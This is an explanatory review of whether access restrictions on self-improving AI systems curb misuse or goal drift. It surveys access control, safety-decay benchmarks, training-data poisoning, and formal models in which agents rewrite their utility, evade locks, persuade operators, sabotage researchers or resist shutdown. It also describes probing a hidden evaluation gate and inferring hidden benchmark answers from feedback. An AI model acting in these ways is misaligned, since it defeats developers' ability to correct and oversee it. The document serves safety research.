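# Access restrictions on self-improving AI systems: do they limit misuse or goal drift?

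## What can be restricted in a self-improving system, and against whom

A self-improving AI system makes lasting changes to its own code, memory, tools, weights or improvement procedure. An early example is Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that could edit its own problem-solving rules and that generated and tested new ones. Its success depended heavily on its user, who read the output and removed unproductive rules (Ren, Chen et al., 2026, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*). Current systems are built around a language model and automate far more of the improvement process, often including the evaluation of results.

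The developers of a self-improving system can restrict which people may use or copy it, and which of its own parts the system may read or rewrite. They have to worry both that somebody may misuse the system and that repeated self-modification may change its goals. A restriction aimed at one of these harms may not cover the other, though it is easy to assume that it does.

### The parts, and one round of improvement

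The weights are the learned numbers that determine how the neural network behaves. The harness is the code that runs the model, gives it tools and memory, and records results. Ren and colleagues, who call the harness a scaffold, describe changes to the weights as slower but more stable, and changes to the harness as faster and easier to reverse. For example, a developer can quickly restore an earlier instruction file, but undoing a round of training means going back to a stored copy of the whole network.

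In a self-improving system, a task agent does the work that users assign, and a meta agent proposes changes to the task agent and sometimes to itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system of this kind. An evaluator (a set of tests, a reward model or a human reviewer) scores each proposed change, and a gate accepts or rejects it, usually based on that score. The system runs in a computing environment that gives it access to certain files and network connections.

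*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides an improvement cycle into four stages. A hypothetical example, based on one of the paper's illustrations, is a coding agent that repairs bugs in a company's software, working from a one-page file of instructions.

1. **Diagnose.** The meta agent reads the log of last week's fifty repairs. Reviewers sent twelve of them back, and in all twelve cases the task agent had not run the tests.
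2. **Propose.** The meta agent drafts a new line for the instruction file: run all the tests before submitting a repair.
3. **Evaluate.** The evaluator sets the task agent twenty bugs it has not met before. With the old file it repairs thirteen, with the new file seventeen. The gate accepts any draft that beats the old file, so this one passes.
4. **Install.** The harness overwrites the file, and every later repair starts from the new version.

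The last step is what makes this self-improvement. A reminder to run the tests on one repair, forgotten afterwards, would not count.

The meta agent may also rewrite the way it makes changes. Pu and colleagues separate the two with a pair of equations, here slightly simplified:

hₜ₊₁ = A(Bₜ, hₜ, Eₜ₊₁)

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

Here h is the way the system does its tasks, B is the set of rules by which it learns, and U is the procedure that revises those rules. E is new experience, F is feedback, and A is the learning process. For example, "run the tests" belongs to h, and a rule such as "draft changes from the most frequent failure" belongs to B. U appears on both sides of the second equation because the procedure produces its own successor, and Pu and colleagues use the term "recursive self-improvement" only for systems in which this happens. In their coding illustrations, the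 task objective and the acceptance criteria are fixed from outside, but the equations don't require this. On their account, B can include the criteria for judging what the system has learned, so a designer who prevents the system from changing its evaluator has already imposed a restriction.

### Permission to use, to read and to change

In computer security, an access control matrix is a standard way to record who may do what. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines it as a grid with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell lists the operations the subject may perform on the object, such as read, write or execute. For a self-improving system, it is enough to distinguish permissions to use, read and change a part.

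In practice, a person or program can have one of these permissions without the others. A customer uses the weights with every request but never reads them. Reading them in full would amount to copying them. The meta agent uses the evaluator whenever it submits a draft, and it can do so without seeing or editing the test questions.

Shirey's definition of access control covers programs and processes as well as human users, so the system itself can have a row in the grid like anybody else. A cautious developer of the invented coding agent might fill it in like this:

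| | Task agent's instructions | Meta agent | Evaluator and gate | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | use | none | none | use |
| Developer's staff | use, read, change | use, read, change | use, read, change | use; a named few may read or change |
| The system itself | use, read, change | use, read | use | use |

The grid shows why "restricting the upper layer" is ambiguous. It can mean restricting customers, so that nobody outside can run, inspect or steal the meta agent. This is meant to stop outsiders from using the improvement loop for their own ends, for instance by supplying an evaluator that rewards working malware. It can also mean restricting the system itself, so that the meta agent cannot rewrite itself, whoever is using it.

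*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) proposes limiting a self-improving AI's own access to high-level kinds of self-improvement. It describes the AI as a stack of levels, with hardware at the bottom and the final goal at the top. Low-level change would continue, since machine learning needs it. Developers would use encryption and a physical division between program memory and working memory to keep the AI from accessing its source code and specialist knowledge of AI design.

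Restricting who can access a system does not imply restricting what the system can change about itself, or vice versa. A laboratory can keep a system secret and still let it rewrite all of its own code. Zhang and colleagues did something closer to the reverse, publishing their code but keeping the evaluation procedure outside the system's control in their main experiments. Restrictions on the system do, however, depend on restricting who can copy it. Anyone who obtains a complete copy can set new restrictions for that copy, and the original developer's limits then apply only to the original.

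*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, makes much the same division. Against bad actors, it relies on restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users and guarding the weights, partly by reducing how many people can access them without anyone else's approval. To guard against a model with bad aims of its own, it treats the model as an untrusted insider, subject to access control, logging and sandboxing. Shirey's glossary defines an insider as an entity that is authorised to use a system's resources but uses them in a way the authorising party did not approve. This description fits a self-improving system well. The system needs permission to change some of its parts to do its job, so the developer cannot simply withdraw that permission.

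Three restrictions come up again and again in discussions of such systems:

- A sandbox is a confined computing environment in which a program has only the files, resources and connections that its operator grants. NIST's *Sandbox* entry, in the glossary of the US standards agency, describes its purpose as controlling software that nobody has reason to trust.
- An air gap is the separation of a computer from all outside networks, so that data crosses only when a person carries it.
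- An access tier is a level of permission for a class of users, such as the public, vetted users or staff.

An access tier determines which people get what access, but it doesn't limit what the system does to itself. A sandbox mostly limits what the system can reach in the outside world. An air gap guards against both intruders and a program getting out, although someone can still carry a harmful file across on a disk. Neither a sandbox nor an air gap restricts what the system changes inside it. If the coding agent may write to its own instruction file, it can do so just as freely within either one. At this point, where the boundary runs matters more than how engineers build the enclosure.

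### Misuse, goal drift and safety decay

Misuse is harmful use of a system by a person who intends the harm. The system may be working exactly as its developers built it. Goal drift happens when the goals a system pursues move away over time from what its developers intended, and it can happen without anyone intending harm. Many failures are neither misuse nor goal drift. If the coding agent brings down a payment service because nobody told it that the service existed, Shah and colleagues would call that a mistake. They cover some aspects of recursive improvement in their plan but explicitly leave goal drift to future work.

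Turchin distinguishes several ways a goal could shift. Subgoals may change, since they are only the current plan for reaching the final goal. The final goal may keep its wording while the system starts to interpret it differently. Or the goal itself may drift when a new architecture has to encode it in a new form. An AI with a garbled goal would have no reason to repair it, because the garbled version would now be its goal. In the case of the coding agent, the developers want software that works. "Make the tests pass" is a sensible subgoal, but it becomes harmful if the tests pass when the software does not work.

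To measure drift, researchers need a known goal and a situation where a competing goal would require different behaviour. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal and then pressured them towards a competing one, for example through emails from stakeholders who urged profit over cutting emissions. They scored both what the agents did and what they failed to do. They also asked a model to state its goal at the end of a run, and had a second model judge which goal the statement matched. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a similar test in a simulated hedge fund, and adds a condition in which the agent continues from the record of a weaker agent that has already drifted. Both tests show how drift can be measured, but they are not direct evidence about self-improving systems, because neither has the agent rewrite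 its own code or weights.

Most experiments on self-improving agents instead measure safety decay, a fall in safe behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) uses the near-identical term "safety alignment decay". Its two measures are the refusal rate (the share of harmful requests the agent turns down) and the attack success rate (the share of harmful attempts that succeed). *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tracks the attack success rate every twenty steps while an agent fills its memory from harmless tasks only, so exposure to harmful instructions cannot explain any change.

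The most explicit definition comes from Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, a benchmark for agents that edit their own instructions, memory procedures and tools. They define an agent's safety, J, as the probability that its behaviour satisfies the safety constraint attached to a task, averaged over a range of tasks. If A₀ is the agent before any update and A_K the same agent after K updates, misalignment has emerged when

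J(A_K) < J(A₀).

The fall is called endogenous when the update process causes it, without an attacker. In this set-up, users can give prompts and feedback but cannot edit the agent's files, and the evolving agent is compared with a paired agent that does not evolve.

The inequality contains no term for what the agent pursues, so "misalignment" is a strong word for it. Das and colleagues themselves list more ordinary explanations. An agent may become too ready to comply, keep sensitive information longer than it should, or carry a habit that was useful in one task into another where it does harm. Its conditions for stopping to ask for confirmation may also weaken, which they call guardrail erosion. If the coding agent installs the line "do not stop to ask questions" because questions slowed its repairs, it may also comply more often with requests for malware, even though its aim hasn't changed.

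Research on language models' internal states supports this caution. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three open chat models with seven or eight billion weights each. At the end of the user's instruction, the models' internal states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. A few positions later, after the formatting markers that close the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. The researchers then asked the models whether harmless requests, such as one about killing the lights in a room, could cause harm, and artificially added each signal to those requests. Adding the harmfulness signal could change the answer from no to yes, while adding the refusal signal tended to leave it at no. Training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal representation of harmfulness.

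In one of their measurements, Llama 3 refused 96% of a set of harmful requests with the usual closing markers in place, but 58.9% without them. The weights were the same, so the formatting change alone removed more than a third of the refusals. A harness that rewrites its own prompts could plausibly make such a change by accident.

These models are small and several generations behind current ones, and the result does not rule out goal drift in a self-improving agent. A system could correctly judge a request harmful and still act on it because its goals had changed. Steady refusals don't rule out drift either, since the coding agent might refuse every request for malware while pursuing only higher test scores. One could tell whether the agent aims to repair the software or only to pass the tests by giving it a bug for which the two require different actions.

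### The routes to each harm

The two harms can also make each other more likely. If an agent's edits to itself weaken its refusals, a malicious customer can misuse it more easily, so a limit on the system might also reduce misuse. Shah and colleagues mention another case involving both harms, in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its weights.

Restrictions on people and restrictions on the system are hard to separate for training data, which here includes the tasks and feedback a system learns from. Pu and colleagues report an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on the Hyperagents system in which the benchmark contained planted tasks. These tasks led the meta agent to install a standing instruction to skip verifying a web server's identity. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on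 a clean benchmark. Someone who plants such tasks needs no permission to use, read or change the meta agent, because the meta agent makes the edit itself with permissions it legitimately holds.

Access restrictions do not correct the evaluator's errors. A developer can stop the system from tampering with the tests, or even from seeing them, but if the tests miss a type of fault, the gate will keep accepting edits that produce it.

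In the table below, the restriction named for each route is a hypothesis, which proofs, experiments and incidents have to support or refute.

| Route | What it would look like for the coding agent | Harm | Restriction that could in principle close it | Party restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside user | A customer asks for malware, or runs the meta agent with an evaluator that rewards it | Misuse | Access tiers that give the public only the task agent and reserve risky uses for vetted users | People outside |
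| Stolen copy | A thief runs the weights and harness without the gate | Misuse; also goal drift, if the thief lets the loop run unchecked | No outside permission to read the weights or code; an air gap around the machines that hold them | People outside |
| Training data | Planted tasks lead the meta agent to install an unsafe instruction | Misuse by whoever planted them; safety decay or goal drift in later versions | Limits on who may add tasks and feedback; a sandbox without connections to unvetted sources | Both |
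| The system's own edits | Accepted changes gradually put passing tests ahead of sound repairs | Goal drift; safety decay | No permission for the system to change the meta agent or the statement of its goal | The system itself |
| The evaluator's errors | The tests miss a type of fault, and the gate accepts edits that exploit the gap | Goal drift; safety decay | No permission for the system to read or change the evaluator, which could stop tampering but would leave an honest error in place | The system itself |

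## Theory: when a self-modifying agent keeps its goals

Locking the statement of a system's goal is useful only if the system would otherwise change it. To study whether it would, theorists usually treat the system as an agent with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. The agent takes whichever action has the highest expected utility, and rewriting itself is one of the possible actions.

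### Omohundro's two arguments

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) asked whether developers could prevent self-improvement by locking up a system's hardware and not telling it how to reach its own machine code. He thought this would fail against an intelligent system, because if changing its code would serve its goals, it has a reason to get around the restrictions. It might alter the environment in which its code runs or persuade a human operator to make the change. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he also considered building in an aversion to self-modification. The system could get around this by building a separate agent to do the improved computation, or by adding a layer of code on top of its own and changing only that layer.

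This argument gives a reason to expect a system to try to get past a barrier, but it doesn't show that the system could succeed. Omohundro limits the claim to systems that are "truly intelligent and powerful", without saying how powerful they must be.

Omohundro also argues that an agent judges a proposed change by its current goals, and that a successor with different goals would serve those badly for as long as it ran. His example is a book-loving agent that a malicious arsonist talks into burning books. The agent would then work against everything it had valued. He therefore expects agents to protect their utility functions and to study any change to themselves carefully before making it.

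Together, the arguments imply that such an agent would try to bypass an access restriction to get a faster algorithm, but would leave its goal unchanged even without a restriction.

Omohundro allows three exceptions, which he considers odd. A utility function might refer to its own stored value, so that changing the value satisfies it. It might take up so much storage that the agent benefits from deleting unused parts. Or an agent in a conflict might visibly adopt a taste for revenge to deter an attacker. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later statement of the argument, adds bargains in which a system agrees to change its goals. A system facing shutdown may accept altered goals as the smaller loss, and a very poor one may take payment to promote a marketer's products. As with planted training tasks, an outsider could cause such a change without permission to make it.

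All this assumes that the agent has a consistent utility function. Omohundro expects one because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and gain nothing, so a self-improving system has a reason to remove the inconsistency. Such systems might end up with consistent utility functions, but current ones may be far from that.

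### Three ways to value the future

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proved under certain assumptions that an agent able to modify its utility function will choose not to. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed that this choice depends on how the agent values a future in which it has changed.

At each step of their model, the agent picks an ordinary action and also the utility function it will use from the next step on. In a parallel version it picks its next policy, the rule that turns its history into actions. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The value Q of an action is the expected utility of the present step plus the discounted value V of what follows. The three kinds of agent compute it differently (the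 notation here is simplified):

Hedonistic: Q = E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)]

Ignorant: Q = E[uₜ + γVₜ(π)]

Realistic: Q = E[uₜ + γVₜ(πₜ₊₁)]

Here uₜ is the agent's current utility function and uₜ₊₁ is the one it is about to install. Its current policy is π, and πₜ₊₁ is the policy it will follow after the change. The subscript on Vₜ means that the agent judges the whole future by its current utility function. A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Ignorant and realistic agents both use their current function, but an ignorant agent predicts that it will go on behaving as it does now, while a realistic agent correctly predicts how its behaviour will change.

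Suppose the coding agent's daily utility is the share of that day's bugs it repairs, which averages 0.8, and γ is 0.9. A constant daily utility of x then has a total discounted value of x/(1 − 0.9), or 10x. While repairing bugs today, the agent can either keep its goal or install a utility function that always returns 1. The new function would give it no reason to work, so suppose it would then stop repairing bugs tomorrow.

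| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Rewrites it |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Indifferent, so it may rewrite it by accident |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent expects the rewrite to bring a perfect score every day. The ignorant agent expects to keep repairing bugs, so it thinks the rewrite makes no difference. Only the realistic agent foresees that it will work one more day and then stop. The rewrite is worth 0.8 under the original function, whichever agent makes it.

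Everitt and colleagues give a similar example, in which a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it set its own utility function. They suggest that, in the worst case, a hedonistic agent would then care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, and could be hard to shut down.

Their main theorem shows that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. A policy that would act worse after some observation has a lower value today, so the agent doesn't select it. Hibbard had shown only that some optimal policy never modifies itself, which is true even for ignorant agents.

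The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The agent maximises expected utility perfectly.
- It knows which of its actions will modify it, and how.
- Neither its utility function nor its beliefs about the environment depend on the modifications themselves.

The model also lets the agent modify itself in any way at any time. This exaggerates what real agents can do, but it means the theorem also covers weaker agents.

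One of the theorem's limits matters for access restrictions. A realistic chess agent won't change its utility function, but the theorem does not rule out that it will alter the program that reports the results of its games. For the coding agent, the equivalent is falsifying the test report.

The theorem also treats the original utility function as correct, but an agent that keeps its goals is safe only if those goals were good. If the function is wrong, a realistic agent will resist correction for the same reason that it avoids drift. Everitt and colleagues add that a realistic agent may modify itself to stop learning about values or exploring, if doing either lowers expected utility by its current utility function.

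*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that even an agent with a correctly specified concern for human welfare can gain by making sure nobody uses their power to override it, since this need not hurt anyone. The argument applies to agents that treat their goal as settled. An agent that is uncertain about its objective prefers to defer to people, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated and the people are reasonably rational.

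### Small errors that grow

No real system maximises perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the rest of the model but let the agent fall short of the best available value by a small amount ε. They proved that, after t steps, the expected loss compared with the first policy can be as large as

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)),

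up to a constant factor. The second term is the most the agent could ever earn. To see where the first term comes from, suppose that a later version of the agent loses an amount δ at step t. From the standpoint of step 1, discounting shrinks this loss to γᵗ⁻¹δ. The first version accepts any loss up to ε, so it accepts a δ of up to ε/γᵗ⁻¹, which grows exponentially with t.

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that does about this badly. It has one action worth 1 and another worth 0, and each version installs the next. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the first 44 versions can take the good action and all later versions can take the worthless one. On day 1 the future loss is 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097 out of a possible 10, which is within the tolerance ε. From day 45 on, the agent earns nothing. Its utility function never changes, so locking it would not have helped.

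Mistaken knowledge has milder effects. An agent that maximises perfectly, but whose utility function is off by up to ε at each step, loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). For ε = 0.01 this is 0.2 out of 10, however long the agent runs. The loss from mistaken beliefs about the environment also has a fixed bound. The errors don't accumulate because the agent never makes a change that looks worse by its own nearly correct standards.

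The exponential decline is a worst case, which Tětek and colleagues do not predict for typical agents. Their model includes no human correction and applies the tolerance ε only to the first version. A developer who held every later version to the same standard would block the 44-day example, although automated gates also have limits. Tětek and colleagues also warn that, in a complex environment, an agent might turn a limited ability to modify itself into an almost unlimited one over time. If so, a partial lock might only slow the process.

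### Goals that nobody wrote down

In these models, the utility function is an explicit object that the agent can consult. A neural network's goals, to the extent it has any, form during training. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) stresses goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to pursue something that was only correlated with reward in training. In one experiment he cites, an agent was rewarded for opening chests in an environment with more chests than keys. When researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were now useless.

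The theorem about realistic agents does not easily apply to a neural network. An agent must know its current goal to compare successors by it, and a network may be unable to read its goal from its weights. Further training could also change the goal without the agent choosing the change.

A developer can use file permissions to protect the reward function used in training, but any goal that the network acquired is stored somewhere in billions of weights. To protect that goal, the developer would have to freeze the weights, which would prevent any learning that changes them. Freezing the weights would also preserve a wrong goal if the network had already learned one.

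### Keeping the goal but losing the ability to learn

An agent can also keep its utility function but make itself worse at learning. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) consider an agent that can change its learning algorithm, the hypotheses it can represent, its architecture, its computing substrate, and the procedure that approves changes. Like a Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a self-improving program, the agent makes a change only after proving that the change raises its utility.

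The result concerns capacity, which the paper measures by VC dimension. This is the largest number of examples that a family of hypotheses can label in every possible way. For instance, rules of the form "yes above this cut-off, no below it" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give either label to a single number but can't label the smaller of two numbers yes and the larger no. If a family has enough capacity to match any labelling of the training examples, a perfect match is no evidence that it will get the next example right.

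Wang and colleagues prove that the agent keeps a general guarantee of learning from enough examples if and only if

sup VC(H′) < ∞,

where H′ ranges over all the families of hypotheses that the agent's own decisions could lead it to adopt. In other words, one finite limit has to cover every version of itself that it might create. The tension arises because extra capacity usually improves the fit to the data at hand, so an agent that approves whatever raises its measured utility may keep adding more.

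They propose accepting an edit only if it reduces error on a separate set of validation examples by a fixed margin and keeps the new model under a preset capacity limit. With high probability, each accepted edit then also lowers the true error. In their numerical experiments, an agent using both tests accepted a few early edits and then stopped, while agents with less careful policies kept changing and did worse on new data.

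The proofs assume that examples come independently from a fixed distribution and that the agent changes one kind of component at a time. The guarantee is also very demanding because it must hold for every possible data distribution. Large neural networks often generalise well even though they have enough capacity to memorise random labels, so losing the guarantee does not mean learning will fail in practice.

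A follow-up paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), applies the idea to human corrections, which are data the agent has to generalise from. If the agent changes what it can represent, how it updates or which edits it accepts, it may perform as well as before while later corrections have less effect. The coding agent might, for example, add a special rule to its instructions for every complaint from a reviewer. It would satisfy every past complaint and still repeat the underlying mistake in the next repair. Locking its goal would not prevent this, but a limit on the number of rules might.

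### Would such an agent refuse to improve itself?

Salib argues that an AI that understood how hard it is to pass on its goals would prefer not to improve itself. He uses words like "fear" as shorthand for how an AI with these incentives would act.

His main example is an AI that was rewarded for making paper clips and learned to value bending metal. It trains a more capable successor with the same reward function. The successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting instead. The successor is an improvement according to the reward function, but for the first AI it is a stronger rival for the same metal. Making exact copies may not solve the problem. If the goal is "metal that I bend", each copy values only the metal it bends itself, so the copies compete with each other.

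Whether a given AI would refuse depends on when it becomes able to recognise this risk, improve itself, and align a successor with its own goals. Salib thinks recognising the risk is easiest and alignment hardest, because most people can follow the arguments about AI risk, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts a pause at roughly human-level ability, "at least if the AIs have any say", until the AIs solve alignment. He notes that Joshua Gans had earlier reached a similar conclusion with economic models, which made the stronger assumptions that an AI could improve itself only by creating specialised power-seeking AIs and could not align them.

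By contrast, *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, though people may not like the result. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because Salib accepts that intelligence is useful and disputes only whether it is worth the risk to the agent. Omohundro takes a middle position, that agents analyse a change very carefully and then work hard to make it once they are confident.

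A more specific objection is that many improvements don't require a successor with new goals. An agent could get faster processors, gather better knowledge or build narrow tools. Salib concedes that better hardware is relatively low-risk, but replies that an AI might have to build a chip factory to get it, which people could notice and stop. This reply works for an AI acting against its developers' wishes, but it has little force when the developers are buying the hardware themselves. Harness edits are also less risky than training a new network because they are easy to undo.

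Salib's argument also applies only to agents that care what happens to their present goals. A hedonistic agent would welcome a successor with an easier goal, and an agent with small optimisation errors might approve each step of a slow decline. Salib excludes tools that people use to improve AI and that have no model of their own goals. The meta agent in a system such as Hyperagents proposes changes because its developers gave it that task. If it had a goal to protect, it might resist through poor work or sabotage while the improvement loop kept running. Salib suggests that AIs might also obstruct human researchers by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. An agent that guards its goals could therefore give developers more reason to restrict its access.

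### Goals about changing goals

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, doubts that locking parts of a system against change will work if the system is at or above human level. He expects the parts that can change to find ways around the locked parts. The system might also ask, bribe or negotiate with people or other AIs to change the locked parts. His reasons are informal rather than proofs, and like Omohundro's argument, they concern very capable systems.

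He proposes giving the system metagoals, which are goals about how its other goals may change. One type is goal stability, which means keeping the top-level goals much the same as the system modifies itself further. Another allows the goals to change, but only gradually.

The stability proposal uses the contraction mapping theorem. Let F stand for one round of self-modification, and let d be the distance between two possible states of the system. (In Goertzel's version the states are probability distributions.) F is a contraction if, for some number c below 1,

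d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y)

for all x and y. If c is 0.5, two systems that start 8 units apart are at most 4 apart after one round, then 2, then 1. Repeating F leads to a single state that F no longer changes.

Goertzel says he only sketches the proofs. Even with full proofs, stability would not be enough for safety. A contraction leads to the same final state from every starting point, so the result depends on F and not on the goals the developers first installed, unless F encodes them. The system could therefore settle permanently on the wrong goals. Limiting the speed of change doesn't determine its direction either, so many small changes could still take the system far from where it began.

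### What this implies for access

These formal models do not include customers, thieves or malicious employees, and Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude changes to the agent's utility function by anyone other than the agent. The theory therefore has no counterpart to an access tier, and its theorems provide no evidence about whether access tiers limit misuse. Goal preservation does not protect against misuse either. If a thief installed a harmful goal in a stolen copy before running it, a realistic agent would protect that goal just as it would have protected the developer's.

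Write protection corresponds to giving the agent in the model only one utility function to choose from, which makes it an ordinary agent that cannot change its goal. In the coding agent example, this removes the option that the hedonistic agent valued at 10 and leaves it with honest work worth 8.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a formal test for whether a goal creates an incentive to tamper with it. The test caps the value of a future with a changed goal at the value of the same future with the goal intact, then checks whether the agent's best actions change. In the example above, the cap lowers the value the hedonistic agent places on the rewrite from 10 to 8, so it no longer prefers the rewrite. The realistic agent's value of 0.8 doesn't change, so it passes the test. The ignorant agent also passes, but it may still rewrite its goal by accident, so a lock can be useful even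 without an incentive to tamper.

| Kind of agent | Effect of locking the statement of its goal | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Removes the change it prefers | It may falsify the information that its utility depends on |
| Ignorant | Prevents accidental changes to the goal | It may damage other parts of itself |
| Realistic and a perfect maximiser | None, since it would keep the goal anyway | It resists correction if the goal is wrong |
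| Realistic with small optimisation errors | None in the worst-case example | Its later policies may serve the goal badly |
| Neural network with a learned goal | Protects the written objective only | Training may change the goal in the weights |
| Agent that changes how it learns | Does not protect its ability to learn | Later corrections may have less effect |

A developer can't tell from the theory which row describes a particular language-model agent. Everitt and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, which trains systems to maximise reward, can lead to hedonistic designs, but a language model doesn't explicitly compute any of their three value functions. Given this uncertainty, it makes sense to stop the system from changing the statement of its goal while allowing authorised staff to do so. Pu and colleagues likewise say that safeguards must distinguish authorised changes in human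 goals from unauthorised drift. If the agent is realistic, though, protecting that statement will matter less than limiting the agent's ability to deceive or obstruct the staff who try to correct it.

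## Theory: what locking or hiding a component can guarantee

The models of goal preservation assume that the agent can tell a good change from a bad one. In a working system, the gate has to make that distinction. Locking or hiding the gate protects it from interference but does not correct its errors. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studied how reliable an automated gate could be in principle.

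### No automated gate is always right

In this model, the current agent and every proposed replacement are computer programs. Each program has a true score, which reflects how good it is and may be impossible to compute. The gate receives the current program p and a candidate q, and it must always finish and answer yes or no. A gate is sound if it accepts only candidates with a higher true score than p, and complete if it accepts every such candidate.

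Moser and colleagues prove that no automated gate can be both sound and complete. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since rejecting everything makes a gate sound and accepting everything makes it complete.

The proof needs only a very simple score. A program scores 1 if, when given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Now take any gate and build a candidate q that does the following:

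1. It runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is a real improvement on p, so the gate is not complete. The gate must either accept or reject q, so it cannot be both sound and complete.

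The definition of q can refer to q itself because Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that such a program exists. The same technique can produce a program that prints its own source code.

The argument also works for more realistic scores, such as average reward or success on a benchmark. It requires only that the score depends on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and that some programs score higher than others. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help. If a gate flipped coins and erred at most a third of the time, trying every possible sequence of flips and taking the more likely answer would produce a gate that is never wrong. Asking only for one good candidate from a list doesn't help either, even if the search procedure can read the code that generates the list.

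Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical tools are old and that the result for a single gate is close to Rice's theorem, which shows that no procedure can decide every question about what programs do. The result is also worst-case, so it rules out a perfect guarantee, but a gate could still be right about nearly every proposal in practice.

### Hiding the gate

Whoever builds q this way needs the gate's code, so a natural response is to keep the code secret. The system would have permission to use the gate but not to read it.

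Hiding the gate's code stops a particular proposer from building the bad case, because without the code the proposer can't put the gate inside q and reverse its answer. But by the theorem, every gate fails on some candidate, whether or not anybody can find it. Moser and colleagues therefore describe secrecy as "a defense against a specific attacker, not a repair of the guarantee". An employee who knows the code or a thief who has copied it could still build the bad case. A gate that changes its internal state between decisions, for example by rotating its tests, has the same problem, because for each state there is a candidate that defeats it.

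Hiding the gate also becomes less effective the more the gate is used. The proposer may be able to query the gate directly to find out whether it would accept a change. If not, it can learn from past decisions and any accompanying scores or comments. With enough information, it can predict the gate's decisions and propose changes that behave differently depending on the prediction. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents on long tasks, reports that an agent worked out hidden answers from the errors reported on more than 400 submissions. The benchmark's developers responded by limiting submissions and making the feedback coarser.

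The only complete remedy is to generate candidates with no feedback from the gate. Moser and colleagues call this a strong restriction. It is especially awkward for self-improvement, because the system usually needs information about which changes worked. Even if the gate reports nothing, a new version could infer from the fact that it is running that the gate accepted it.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, calculate how much information the gate's decisions alone can reveal. In their setup, the gate reuses a fixed set of hidden tests in every round, and the proposer learns only which candidate, if any, was accepted. Suppose the proposer offers eight candidates per round and the gate has accepted two by the start of round 10. There are 36 ways to choose the two rounds and 64 ways to choose the two winners, which makes 2,304 possible histories.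 Each history could have led the proposer to eight different new candidates, so the gate has to be strict enough that none of the 18,432 possible candidates is likely to pass by luck.

Their method shares out one allowance for error among all these possibilities and all the rounds. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of any false acceptance during the whole run, the allowance for one comparison in this example is

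0.05 / (10 × 11 × 3 × 4 × 36 × 8³),

or about two in a billion. The factors 10 × 11 and 3 × 4 leave some of the allowance for other rounds and other numbers of acceptances. As the history grows, the gate needs stronger evidence, and it starts to reject small but real improvements. A larger set of tests makes such improvements easier to detect.

Sun and colleagues tested this on a program that classifies types of forest, with a small language model proposing changes over 200 rounds. Among selection methods modelled on existing self-improving systems, up to 20.7% of accepted changes brought no improvement on separate data. The new gate accepted no such changes, but its practical benefit was modest. With 2,000 hidden tests, a gate that took the best-scoring candidate made 75 false acceptances over 30 runs, yet its final gain was 7.04 percentage points, against 7.02 for the stricter gate. False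 acceptances would matter more if some changes were dangerous and not just useless.

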